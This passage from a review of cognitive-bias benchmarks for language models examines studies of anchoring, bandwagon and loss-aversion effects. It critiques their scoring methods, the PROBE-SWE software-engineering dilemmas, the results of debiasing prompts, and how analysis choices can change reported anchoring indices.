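| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| WizardLM-2 7B | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Random choice | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

There is little sign that some models are more susceptible to biasing cues in general. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest anchoring score of all 20 models but no measurable loss aversion, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest bandwagon score but almost no loss aversion. Model size doesn't explain much either. The three Llama 3.1 models, which range from 8 to 405 billion parameters, rank in no consistent order across the biases.

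In the loss-aversion column, a model that always took the coin toss would score −1, and one that chose at random would score about 0. When the coin toss pays more on average, an agent that weighs gains and losses equally and doesn't mind risk should always take it, so a score of −1 rather than 0 would indicate no loss aversion. The zeros for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro may mean that they took the sure gain about half the time instead of maximising their average winnings.

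Anchoring is the most convincing of the three results. It has an actual clean prompt for comparison, and random guessing scores 0. Nineteen of the 20 models moved in the predicted direction, but the formula does not show how far, in percentage points.

### Adding a neutral turn

In a conversation, the user has usually written something before the decision comes up, which a pair of isolated prompts leaves out. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) added a user message before pairs from the benchmark. They tested eight models on nine biases, including the three discussed here.

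Each pair appears under three conditions. In the first, the model gets the control and treatment versions with nothing before them, as in the original benchmark. In the second, a neutral message from the user comes before them. In the third, the user's message expresses a bias. In an invented example for the budget decision, the user writes "I'm going through next year's budget this afternoon" in the neutral condition and "Every other firm in our industry is doing this, so it must be right" in the biased one. The model answers both versions in every condition, so the experiment has six answers per item and three scores.

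The bias in the user's message can differ from the one being tested. Weerasekara and colleagues paired each of nine tested biases with user messages expressing each of the same nine, and generated 300 messages for each of the 81 combinations, 24,300 in total. A jury of three language models checked that each message sounded natural and expressed the intended bias more strongly than any other.

The neutral message makes it possible to split the total change in two:

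presence effect = average score with a neutral message − average score with no message

content effect = average score with a biased message − average score with a neutral message

All of these averages use the absolute value of m. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 with a neutral one and 0.401 with a biased one. Adding a neutral message therefore raised the average by 0.086 (the presence effect), and replacing it with a biased one lowered the average by 0.035 (the content effect). Without the neutral condition, an experimenter would have seen only the net rise of 0.051 and would probably have attributed it to the user's bias.

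| Model | No message | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | +0.086 | −0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.424 | +0.061 | −0.039 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.342 | +0.058 | −0.028 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | +0.052 | −0.018 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.367 | +0.046 | −0.007 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | +0.025 | +0.009 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | +0.019 | −0.020 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.393 | −0.101 | +0.037 |

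Seven of the eight models had a positive presence effect, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. For Llama-3.1-8B, Weerasekara and colleagues report t = 13.31, and values above about 2 usually count as significant. But each scenario has a single neutral message, reused for all nine kinds of biased message, so the same difference seems to enter the calculation nine times. Counting it once would divide t by the square root of 9, leaving about 4.4. That is still clear evidence for Llama, but GPT-4o's effect of +0.019 might not be significant after the same correction.

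The content effect is an average over many small changes in both directions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the biased message lowered the absolute score in 30.6% of cases, raised it in 26.4%, and left it unchanged in 43%.

Results also varied by bias. For anchoring, both effects were close to zero, meaning that a message from the user barely changed how strongly the models responded to the anchor, not that the models resisted it. Anchoring scores from isolated prompts may therefore carry over to short conversations. Biased messages lowered scores for the bandwagon effect more than for almost any other bias.

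Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an openly biased message triggers a resistance the models learned in training. If so, the resistance must be fairly general, because a message expressing the tested bias had no more effect than one expressing a different bias. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average changes were −0.020 and −0.026, a difference well within chance. A user who appeals to what everyone else is doing doesn't seem to make the model resist majorities in particular.

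The content effect compares biased messages with neutral ones, but the biased messages might also be longer or more forceful. The researchers adjusted for word count, assertiveness and emotional tone only when they compared biased messages that matched the tested bias with biased messages that didn't.

### When noise counts as bias

A larger problem with dropping the minus signs is that random variation can look like bias. Suppose a model scores +0.4 on one pair and −0.4 on another. The ordinary average is 0, as we would expect from a model whose scores vary without favoring either direction. The average of the absolute scores is 0.4, which looks like a substantial bias.

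Malberg and colleagues also report average absolute scores over all 30 biases. Their 20 models score between 0.30 and 0.40, and random choice scores 0.54. By this measure, random choice is more biased than every model, although its ordinary average is 0.00. If both answers are picked at random from the eleven percentages and the references are 0, the average absolute score is 65/121, or 0.54.

A rise in the absolute score after a neutral message could therefore mean that the model followed cues more, or that its answers became less consistent. The second possibility is quite plausible for Llama-3.1-8B, which had the lowest score on general knowledge questions and the largest presence effect of the eight models. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't rule it out, because a model can give the same answer every time to one prompt and a different answer to a slightly altered one.

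Absolute scores also count bias in the opposite direction. Weerasekara and colleagues tested nine biases, including status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. In the original benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.61 on it and the 70B version −0.53, so both strongly preferred change. Without the minus signs, these become two of the most biased results in the set. Weerasekara and colleagues report that messages can increase status quo bias in several models, but an increase in the absolute score might reflect an even stronger preference for change.

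They used absolute values because ordinary subtraction can make a drop in bias look like a rise. If a message moved a score from −0.5 to 0, subtraction would show a rise of 0.5, even though the model had ended up with no bias. It is better to average the signed scores for each bias before taking the absolute value, so that random variations cancel out and a reversal stays visible.

This criticism may not apply to every figure, because the paper describes its score in two ways. The main text uses Malberg and colleagues' formula. An appendix describes a choice among three options, scored 0, 0.5 or 1 against an answer key. That second score can't be negative, so taking its absolute value would change nothing, but it also doesn't compare a control answer with a treatment answer.

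### Repeating a question and rewording it

A bias score can be inaccurate for two reasons that need different remedies. The model might have answered differently on another try, which is sampling error, or if the experimenter had phrased the cue differently. Wadi and Fredette, in *A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models*, object to tests that take a single answer from each model, because they ignore how much the answers vary. They propose repeated sampling, and still find a significant effect of bias-inducing prompts when they use it.

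Testing more pairs with the same wording reduces only the sampling error. Suppose the average score varies across wordings of the anchoring question with a standard deviation of 0.10, and scores for individual pairs vary around each wording's average with a standard deviation of 0.5. With one wording and 1,000 pairs, the sampling error is 0.5 / √1000, or about 0.016, but the error from the choice of wording is still 0.10. Using ten wordings with 100 pairs each requires the same number of answers and leaves the sampling error at 0.016, but cuts the wording error to 0.10 / √10, or about 0.03.

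Malberg and colleagues' benchmark is closer to the first design. Its 200 scenarios vary the industry, the job and the decision, and the anchoring pairs also vary the number. But the anchor always appears in the same sentence, a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than a given percentage. The 0.39 is a good estimate of how the models respond to that sentence in many settings. A number in a colleague's email or in last year's accounts might have a larger or smaller effect, and we couldn't learn which by adding more scenarios that use the same sentence.

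### Testing without a control version

*The Bias is in the Details*, the 45-model study from September 2025, varies its prompts more but has no control version without the biasing cue. Psychologists helped write its 220 scenarios. The researchers filled in each scenario in 25 ways and wrote each result at five levels of detail, which made 27,500 prompts. They then classed each answer on its own as biased, unbiased or unrelated. The study covers loss aversion under the name of prospect theory, but not the bandwagon effect.

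An example from the paper shows what a control would have added. The prompt says that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year, then asks how many people live in the state. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as anchoring, since the true figure is above 20 million. But a model without knowledge of Florida's population might give such an answer even with no anchor in the prompt. The loss-aversion example has a similar problem. The choice is between a sure 100 coins and a gamble worth 150 on average with a 20% chance of losing 50. Taking the sure coins counts as biased, although plain caution would lead to the same choice.

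Unrelated answers cause the opposite error. The resistance score is the share of all answers that aren't biased, so unrelated answers raise a model's score.

This may explain why the two benchmarks gave different results on model size. *The Bias is in the Details* found that larger models tended to be less biased, while Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between bias and either size or general ability. Larger models are more likely to give correct facts, such as the population of Florida, so they would give fewer answers that look anchored even if anchors affected them just as much. Running the same 27,500 prompts without the cue would show how much of the larger models' advantage comes from knowledge.

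## Software engineering dilemmas with matched logic and difficulty

Testing whether cues have more effect on hard tasks than on easy ones requires a measure of each task's difficulty. In *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?*, Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues (2025) introduced PROBE-SWE, a benchmark that includes such a measure. The professional questions of Lyu and colleagues and the management scenarios of Malberg and colleagues did not have one. PROBE-SWE contains about 2,400 pairs of dilemmas that a software engineer might put to a chatbot. Each dilemma offers two options, one correct, and the biased version adds a cue that favours the wrong one. The pairs cover eight biases, including anchoring and the bandwagon effect but not loss aversion. In 2026, Sovrano and colleagues used the same pairs to test ways of reducing the cues' effect.

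### Building a pair

The researchers first wrote 16 pairs of dilemmas by hand, two for each bias, based on published examples of engineers' mistakes. In each dilemma, an engineer describes a problem in the first person and asks which of two options to choose. In the biased version of the bandwagon pairs, someone senior, such as a team leader, presses for the wrong option. The unbiased version replaces that person with someone less influential.

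An invented pair of dilemmas might involve a payment program that crashes on some orders. Option A is to hide the error message, and option B is to find the cause and add a test. A new colleague suggests A in the unbiased version, while the team leader pushes for A in the biased version.

To check that both versions have the same correct answer, the researchers translated them into Prolog, a logic programming language. A Prolog program consists of facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by searching for rules that lead from the facts to a conclusion. For the payment program, the facts would include that A leaves the cause in place and B removes it, and one rule would be to choose an option that removes the cause. The computer tries A, which fails the rule, then tries B and returns it. The team leader's opinion can appear among the facts, but no rule uses it, so the answer and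 the number of steps stay the same.

Three models then wrote variations on the 16 pairs: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek R1 Distill, a version of Llama 70B trained to reason at length. Each model also translated its own dilemmas into Prolog and judged them. A pair had to pass several checks:

1. The two versions are nearly identical, with a similarity score of at least 0.90 (0.85 for framing) but below 0.99.
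2. Both Prolog programs use the same rules and reach the same answer in the same number of steps.
3. The model, given a definition of the bias, confirms that only the biased version favours the wrong option. It judges each pair three times and must agree with itself at least 80% of the time, which in practice means all three times.
4. The model turns the Prolog program back into prose, and the result resembles the original dilemma.
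5. The model chooses the same option as Prolog in at least four runs out of five.

A final check removed dilemmas that were too similar to those written for another bias. In all, the checks rejected 14,849 candidates and accepted 2,400 pairs. Three computer scientists then reviewed a random sample of 120 pairs. By majority vote, they judged that 98% had a cue towards the wrong option in the biased version only, and that 88% of the Prolog programs matched their dilemma.

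### Sensitivity by bias and by model

The score is the share of pairs on which the model's decision changes:

bias sensitivity = pairs with different decisions / all pairs

Unlike the flip rate, it counts changes in either direction, including from the wrong option to the right one.

Averaged over six models, sensitivity ranged from 5.9% for anchoring to 35.3% for hindsight bias, which here means judging a past decision by how it turned out. Hyperbolic discounting, a preference for quick benefits over larger later ones, also had a strong effect. The highest scores for hindsight bias and hyperbolic discounting reached 70%.

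The anchoring average combines very different results from dilemmas written by different models. All six models scored above 11% on the anchoring pairs from DeepSeek R1 Distill and close to zero on the pairs from the other two generators. Sensitivity to framing likewise ranged from 39% on DeepSeek's pairs to 5% on GPT-4o mini's. Different generators could easily have produced a different average.

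Not all the anchors are numbers. The handwritten pairs use a suggested price and an initial time estimate, but one generated cue describes what a team did on a previous project. The 5.9% figure therefore covers a broader idea of anchoring than the wheel-of-fortune experiment did, and it has no equivalent on the anchoring index.

GPT-4.1 mini was the most stable of the six models, averaging at most 15% at every level of difficulty. Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.9% on the easiest dilemmas and 22.7% on the hardest. All six models are small or inexpensive, and newer ones have since overtaken them. Sovrano and colleagues chose them partly to save money, estimating that the 2026 experiments would have cost about $3,400 on GPT-5.2 and $7,400 on Claude Opus 4.6.

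### Do harder dilemmas make cues stronger?

Sovrano and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of Prolog steps and sorted the dilemmas into four tiers: up to 4 steps, 5 to 7, 8 to 11, and 12 or more. The table compares the top and bottom tiers.

| Bias | Change in sensitivity, lowest to highest tier (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | +33.7 | 25.5 to 41.8 |
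| Framing | +23.1 | 17.0 to 29.1 |
| Availability | +9.8 | 2.8 to 16.8 |
| Bandwagon | +8.8 | 4.5 to 13.1 |
| Anchoring | +3.8 | 2.2 to 5.3 |
| Overconfidence | −1.0 | −8.4 to 6.5 |
| Hindsight | −17.3 | −28.8 to −5.6 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | −17.7 | −22.0 to −13.3 |

Sensitivity rose with difficulty for five biases, including anchoring and the bandwagon effect. Models may rely more on a cue when the answer is harder to work out. But their answers may also become less consistent on hard dilemmas, and inconsistency raises the sensitivity score even if the cue has no effect.

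If a model picks the wrong option with probability e, independently in each version, its two decisions differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Raising the error rate from 2% to 7% therefore raises sensitivity from 3.9% to 13.0%, even if the cue has no effect. This 9.1-point rise is slightly larger than the rise for the bandwagon effect. The fifth check in the construction limits such errors for the model that wrote the dilemma, but not for the other five models that answered it.

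Inconsistency alone can't explain these results. It should raise sensitivity on hard dilemmas for every bias, yet sensitivity to hindsight and hyperbolic discounting fell. It also can't produce scores of 70%, because 2e(1 − e) is never above 50%. The near-zero anchoring scores on two of the three sets of dilemmas show that an added phrase doesn't necessarily change the answers. With bandwagon cues, the models' explanations mentioned trends and the team more often, as we would expect if the cue had influenced the decision. Still, inconsistency could explain much of the smaller increases for anchoring and the bandwagon effect.

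The 2026 experiments ran each version five times, so the repeated runs of the unbiased version should show how inconsistent the models were at each tier. Subtracting this inconsistency rate from the sensitivity would give a better estimate of the cue's own effect.

The difficulty tiers may also differ in which models generated their dilemmas. DeepSeek R1 Distill's dilemmas produced the highest sensitivity overall. If they also tended to need more steps, part of the apparent effect of difficulty would come from how that model writes cues. Comparing the tiers within each generator's dilemmas would test this.

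### How much the matching controls

Equal numbers of steps don't guarantee equal difficulty for a language model. The count depends on how a dilemma was translated into Prolog, and another translation could be longer or shorter. Models are also sensitive to features of a problem that aren't part of its logic. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models solved well-known puzzles but tended to fail versions altered to make them trivial, with errors that suggested they had memorised the originals. They failed even when they could solve differently worded problems that needed the same logic. In PROBE-SWE, a cue might make a dilemma resemble a familiar text in which the other option is right, without adding any Prolog steps.

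The biased versions are also longer, averaging 106 words in the handwritten pairs against 93 for the unbiased ones. The bandwagon pairs control for this fairly well, because the less influential person acts as a neutral cue. In the anchoring pairs, the unbiased version leaves out the initial number, so part of the measured effect could come from the additional text, as with the neutral user messages that Weerasekara and colleagues tested.

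A third version of each dilemma would help. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles*, by Jahara, Dredze and Levy, uses puzzles in three variants: one that fits a social stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is neutral. The dilemmas could similarly include a cue towards the wrong option, a cue towards the right one or a neutral sentence of the same length. Accuracy should fall with the first cue and rise with the second if the model follows the team leader, but fall with both if the extra text merely confuses it.

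A harder problem is that Prolog can only show that a cue is irrelevant under the rules in the program. In the payment example, adding a rule that an engineer should follow the team leader's instructions could change the answer in the biased version, and the pair would then fail the check. The generating model writes the rules, under instructions to base them on best practice in software engineering. Human reviewers judged 96% of the rules appropriate, but that doesn't show that no relevant rules are missing.

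Engineers often have good reason to care about popularity, because a widely used software library is more likely to have good documentation, regular updates and users who have already found the worst bugs. Sovrano and colleagues searched DevGPT, a collection of conversations between developers and ChatGPT, for cues that could induce bias. By a deliberately conservative count, 97 of 5,269 coding prompts contained at least one explicit cue. Five of the 97 had bandwagon cues, including "it looks like linregress is popular, implement the above using it". Following this instruction is hardly a bias. The function's popularity is also a modest point in its favour, though it can't show that the function suits the task.

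### Which prompts reduced the effect

The 2026 experiments added instructions to the standard prompt and measured sensitivity again with the same six models.

| Added instruction | Bias sensitivity |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| Reason step by step | 16.1% |
| Explain why the decision might be biased | 13.3% |
| Avoid the influence of cognitive biases | 10.3% |
| Act as an unbiased software engineer | 10.2% |
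| Both of these: avoid biases and act as an unbiased engineer | 8.3% |
| Use the rules from the benchmark's Prolog program | 7.6% |
| Describe the relevant best practices, then apply them | 7.2% |
| Describe and apply best practices, and avoid biases | 6.3% |

Asking for best practices and warning about bias roughly halved sensitivity to it. Combining the warning with the role of an unbiased engineer also reduced sensitivity, and the reduction was statistically significant overall but not for any individual bias.

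Step-by-step reasoning made the models more sensitive to biasing cues. The standard prompt already asked for a short explanation before the decision, so this result shows only the effect of longer reasoning. DeepSeek R1 Distill, the one model trained to reason at length, was also the most sensitive of the six in this experiment. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that a cue skews the reasoning, so more reasoning amplifies the bias. Another possible explanation is that longer answers vary more from one prompt to the next.

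With the best-practice instruction and the warning, sensitivity to bandwagon cues fell significantly, to just under 6%. Sensitivity to anchoring fell to about 3.5%, but it was already low and the drop was not significant. Asking the model to describe best practices could increase its sensitivity to hindsight bias, whereas supplying the benchmark's own rules reduced it. Perhaps a model that has been told how a decision turned out picks the practices that fit the outcome.

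The best combination helped proportionally least on the hardest dilemmas. It reduced sensitivity from 8.1% to 3.5% in the lowest tier but only from 17.0% to 12.2% in the highest, where the reduction was not significant.

Lower sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean better advice. If the correct option is A half the time, a prompt that made a model always choose A would reduce sensitivity to zero but get half the answers wrong. The best-practice instruction is much more sensible, but it tells the model to use the same standard as the answer key. An engineer who has to satisfy an impatient team leader may want advice that takes the leader into account.

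Sovrano and colleagues also tested the best combination without a forced choice. They replaced the final question in 40 dilemmas with "What do you suggest?" and had people identify which option each answer recommended. GPT-4o mini's recommendation changed on 16 of the 40 pairs with the ordinary prompt and on 11 with the best combination. Llama 3.1 8B's changed on 16 and 12. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

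These numbers are hard to interpret because the researchers deliberately chose dilemmas in which the cue had changed the decision under the ordinary prompt but not under the remedy. If those results had carried over, the cue would have changed all 40 recommendations without the remedy and none with it. The open-ended format and regression toward the mean may each explain some of the difference, since some of the original successes were probably luck. A random sample of all the dilemmas would give a fairer estimate of how well the remedy works in ordinary conversation.

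## High and low numbers placed before estimation questions

When the answer is a number, experimenters can measure how far an anchor moves it, whereas in the software dilemmas they could only see whether the decision changed. They present the anchor in three main ways. They can first ask whether the answer is higher or lower than the anchor, as Tversky and Kahneman did with a number from a wheel of fortune. They can put the anchor in the task itself, like a seller's opening price in a negotiation. Or they can mention a number that has nothing to do with the question.

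The first two can be informative, while an unrelated number should not affect the estimate. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, told models playing sellers to use anchoring as a tactic in simulated price negotiations, and found that it affected models as it does people. But an asking price is some evidence of what the goods are worth, so a buyer who considers it may be acting sensibly.

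### Comparison questions and unrelated numbers

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions that uses comparison questions and unrelated numbers. DeepSeek-R1 proposed questions based on human examples, and human annotators then filtered them and looked up the true values. The annotators preferred facts that models were unlikely to have memorised, such as how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter instead of how tall it is.

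Sixty of the questions start with a comparison to a number, the anchor. For example, the model first has to say whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, replying only "Higher" or "Lower". It then gets the question again in the same conversation and gives an estimate. Each question has a low and a high anchor, both between half and twice the true value. Huang and colleagues collected 100 answers per anchor and calculated the anchoring index from the medians, ignoring its sign. They counted a question as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the two sets of answers differed significantly.

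The other forty questions follow an unrelated number. "The slot machine stopped on 114" comes before a question about the weight of a pelican. There is only one anchor per question, so Huang and colleagues used a relative error instead of an index:

relative error = average of |answer with the number − answer without it| / answer without it

Here a question counts as anchored if the relative error is above 0.2 and the difference is significant.

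| Model | Index after comparison | Anchored after comparison | Relative error after unrelated number | Anchored after unrelated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.500 | 50.0% | 0.540 | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 0.623 | 67.5% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.590 | 58.6% | 0.299 | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 0.233 | 35.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 0.230 | 34.2% |
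| Falcon3 7B | 0.389 | 38.5% | 0.332 | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 0.270 | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 0.164 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 0.114 | 12.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 0.321 | 33.3% | 0.080 | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.278 | 31.7% | 0.112 | 15.0% |

Larger models generally did better, and the two reasoning models had the lowest overall shares of anchored questions, 22% and 25%. Huang and colleagues also conclude that unrelated numbers anchor models less than comparisons do, which is plausible, but they use very different standards to count a question as anchored in the two cases. The Eiffel Tower question has a true answer of 15 cm and an unrelated anchor of 514. If a model answers 15 without the anchor, an answer of 18 with it reaches the 0.2 threshold, although that is less than 1% of the way from 15 to 514. The threshold for comparison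 questions requires moving roughly 40% of the way, which here would take an answer of about 215 cm.

Like Weerasekara and colleagues' absolute scores, the relative error ignores direction, so random variation increases it. Huang and colleagues discard the highest and lowest 15% of answers. If the remaining answers to a question still had a standard deviation of 20%, two picked at random would differ by about 23% on average, which is above the threshold, even if the anchor had no effect. The significance test should rule out most of these cases, but with 70 pairs of answers, an average shift of about 7% would be significant. A shift away from the anchor would also count. This could partly explain the high scores of the two smallest models, whose answers probably vary most. A neutral cue, such as a sentence about a slot machine without a number, would show how high the relative error is without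 an anchor.

The comparison questions give a better measure because the high and low versions differ only in the number, but the index still depends on how far apart the anchors are. In one question, about how much the model would pay for a cinema ticket, the anchors are $12.13 and $21.22. If the model's answer rises from $14 with the low anchor to $18 with the high one, the index is 0.44, which is enough to count as anchored if the difference is significant.

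Huang and colleagues compare these indices with a human range of 0.4 to 0.6 and conclude that most models anchor at least as strongly as people. Six of the 11 models reach 0.4, a bare majority. The anchors also differ. Jacowitz and Kahneman's high anchor for the Mississippi was nearly 29 times the low one, while in SynAnchors the ratio is at most about four.

### Reasoning and other remedies

The reasoning models are also much larger than most of the other models and can probably answer more of the questions correctly without an anchor, so their low scores don't show that reasoning reduces anchoring. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the model was not anchored. They suggest that other considerations may have diluted the anchor's influence, but the model may instead have already been able to estimate those answers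 well without the anchor.

Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each of two smaller models with and without a remedy. The table gives the share of all questions that counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Ask the model to think carefully about the question | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Supply a relevant background fact | 50.5% | 40.0% |
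| Ask it to rethink its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Train it further on its answers without anchors | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Ask it to set its own criteria first, then answer | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Setting criteria first helped Llama the most. With this instruction, the model first works out how it would judge the quantity if it had no reference value, using up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). On comparison questions, this reduced the anchored share from 38.3% to 19.0% for Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% for Qwen. After unrelated numbers, however, the share rose from 29.0% to 33.3% for Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% for Qwen. The extra reasoning may have made the answers more varied, which would raise the relative error even if the anchor had no more influence. The background facts may have worsened Llama's results because many contain numbers, such as the 27.8 million households in the UK.

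Lou and Sun also had little success with simple prompts in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). It was not enough to ask the model to reason step by step, think about general principles first, ignore the hint or reflect on its answer. They recommend collecting hints from many angles so that no single one dominates. But their hints were facts and expert opinions, according to Huang and colleagues, and a model that ignored every expert would often give worse answers. Lou and Sun's recommendation is therefore more like good research practice than a cure for a bias.

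The evidence on more capable models is also mixed. According to the review of earlier work in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), Takenami and colleagues also found less anchoring in reasoning models, but Lou and Sun found that it persisted in the stronger GPT models.

To find out where in a model the anchor acts, Huang and colleagues scrambled selected words in the input of Llama 3.1 8B. They then restored the model's original internal values one layer at a time and measured how far its answer recovered. Restoring the values for the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" had an effect only in layers before the middle of the network. Restoring those for the model's own first reply of "Higher" or "Lower" had little effect. This suggests that anchoring isn't simply a matter of consistency with the first reply, although the test covered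 only ten questions, all chosen because the model had been anchored on them.

### The same number from a random generator or a reliable source

In November 2026, Jhang reported an experiment that separates the effect of a number from the effect of a reason to believe it. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that its hypotheses, methods and planned analysis were published before the data was collected. In one version, the prompt says the number came from an unrelated random-number generator and asks whether the answer is higher or lower. In the other, it says the number came from a "reliable reference source". Both versions use the same numbers, so a model that responds only to the number should give the same estimates.

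The experiment uses 50 questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 written by Jhang. Jhang had first rejected 24 of the 60 SynAnchors comparison questions, 19 of them because, like the cinema ticket question, they had no factual answer. Each question appears without an anchor, and with a high and a low anchor under both descriptions. The high anchor is 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor is the true value divided by 1.5.

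The score is an anchoring index on a logarithmic scale:

log index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Suppose the true value is 300, so the anchors are 450 and 200. If the model estimates 330 after the high anchor and 280 after the low one, the index is ln(330/280) / ln(450/200) = 0.164 / 0.811 = 0.20.

The ordinary index is also 0.20, (330 − 280) / (450 − 200). The two differ when a model's estimates are far from the truth. If the model had estimated 3,300 and 2,800 instead, the ordinary index would be 500 / 250 = 2, which looks like extreme anchoring. The log index would still be 0.20, because it measures only the proportional change, which is the same in both cases. It also puts both anchors at the same distance from the truth, whereas in ordinary units 450 is 150 away and 200 is 100 away.

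Jhang tested six configurations: GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex program, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash with low and with high reasoning effort, and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B (with reasoning off). Each gave either a single estimate or five weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged.

With random numbers and a single estimate, Qwen3-8B had a mean index of about 0.946. Since the high anchor is 2.25 times the low one, its estimates after the high anchor were typically about 2.15 times those after the low anchor. It nearly copied a number that the prompt had described as random. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.039, a difference of about 3% between the two estimates. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices. For Sonnet and gpt-oss-120b, the preregistered test found no significant effect of random anchors, which doesn't prove the effect was zero.

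Asking for five estimates reduced anchoring in Qwen3-8B, lowering the index to 0.338, but increased it in gpt-oss-120b, raising the index to 0.197. The second figure corresponds to a difference of about 17% between estimates after high and low anchors, up from 3%.

Jhang also planned to test anchoring formally in GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini, but they gave too many correct answers in a trial run on ten other questions, so their anchoring results are only descriptive. This screening is useful because a model that has memorized the answer can have a low index without being good at ignoring irrelevant numbers. (The next group of experiments compares known facts with invented quantities.) Qwen3-8B's results are also descriptive because Jhang kept it only as a benchmark, but its index of 0.946 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

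### How large the gap between the two descriptions should be

Jhang calls the gap between the two descriptions source selectivity:

source selectivity = log index with the reliable source − log index with the random number

The six configurations did not all respond the same way to the two descriptions. Qwen3-8B's index for single estimates was already 0.946 with random numbers, so a reliable source could raise it by only about 0.05 unless the estimates overshot the anchors.

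A larger gap isn't always better. Suppose a model forms its own estimate and then averages it with the source's number on the log scale, giving the source a weight of w. Its own estimate is the same after both anchors and cancels out when we subtract, so the log index equals w. For a random number, w should be 0. For a reliable source it depends on who knows more. If the errors of the model and the source are independent, the most accurate average uses

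w = (model's error)² / [(model's error)² + (source's error)²]

where each error is a standard deviation on the log scale. A model with a typical error of 0.4, facing a source with an error of 0.2, should give the source a weight of 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.80. If the model's error is only 0.05, the right weight is about 0.06. Both models would be behaving ideally, yet one would have a source selectivity of 0.80 and the other 0.06.

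Jhang similarly notes that the "reliable" numbers are all off by a factor of 1.5, so a model that knows the answer may reasonably ignore them. The index with random numbers is easier to interpret, because its ideal value is always 0.

AnchorBench (Borjigin et al., 2026) makes a related distinction. Jhang describes it as separating plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and placing them in several parts of the prompt. Varying the placement is an advantage over Jhang's experiment, which presents each description in only one way. But Jhang's experiment uses identical numbers, so one set of anchors cannot work better simply because its values are more believable.

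### One anchoring test in 2,430 versions

Published indices for a single model can differ a lot. GPT-4o's index is 0.340 on the comparison questions in SynAnchors but 13.12% in the pricing scenario used by *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, which also reports 5.67% for GPT-4.5. The other models in that paper gave the same answer in all 20 runs under both anchors. Because their answers didn't vary, those 20 runs carry about as much information as one, and any rounding of prices could hide a small shift.

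The probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers can reveal shifts too small to change the answer itself. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured these probabilities in six open models. It also estimated the anchor's own contribution by adding and removing each part of the prompt in every combination and averaging the change. The anchors mostly had a positive effect, but its size varied substantially between models.

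The choice of model is only one source of variation. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran an anchoring test in every combination of these choices:

- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three system prompts (standing instructions to the model): a human-like persona, an incentive, or none
- three distances for the anchor: high, medium and low
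- three deliveries: a comparison question, a number embedded in the text, or an incidental number
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers: keep them or remove them

That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions, each with its own anchoring index. The indices ran from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, where estimates shifted by more than the gap between the high and low anchors. Vaccaro gives the typical human range as 0.3 to 0.6. Someone who reported only a few of these versions could conclude that models anchor like people, don't anchor at all, or move away from the anchor.

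Testing several models doesn't solve this if the researcher chooses which to report. A researcher can pick three models out of nine in 84 ways. Even if the researcher averages over all five questions, the other choices can be combined in 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 ways, so the same data could produce 84 × 54 = 4,536 different three-model papers. In some, all three models would show human-like anchoring. Readers would take the agreement as a sign of robustness, without knowing what the other combinations showed.

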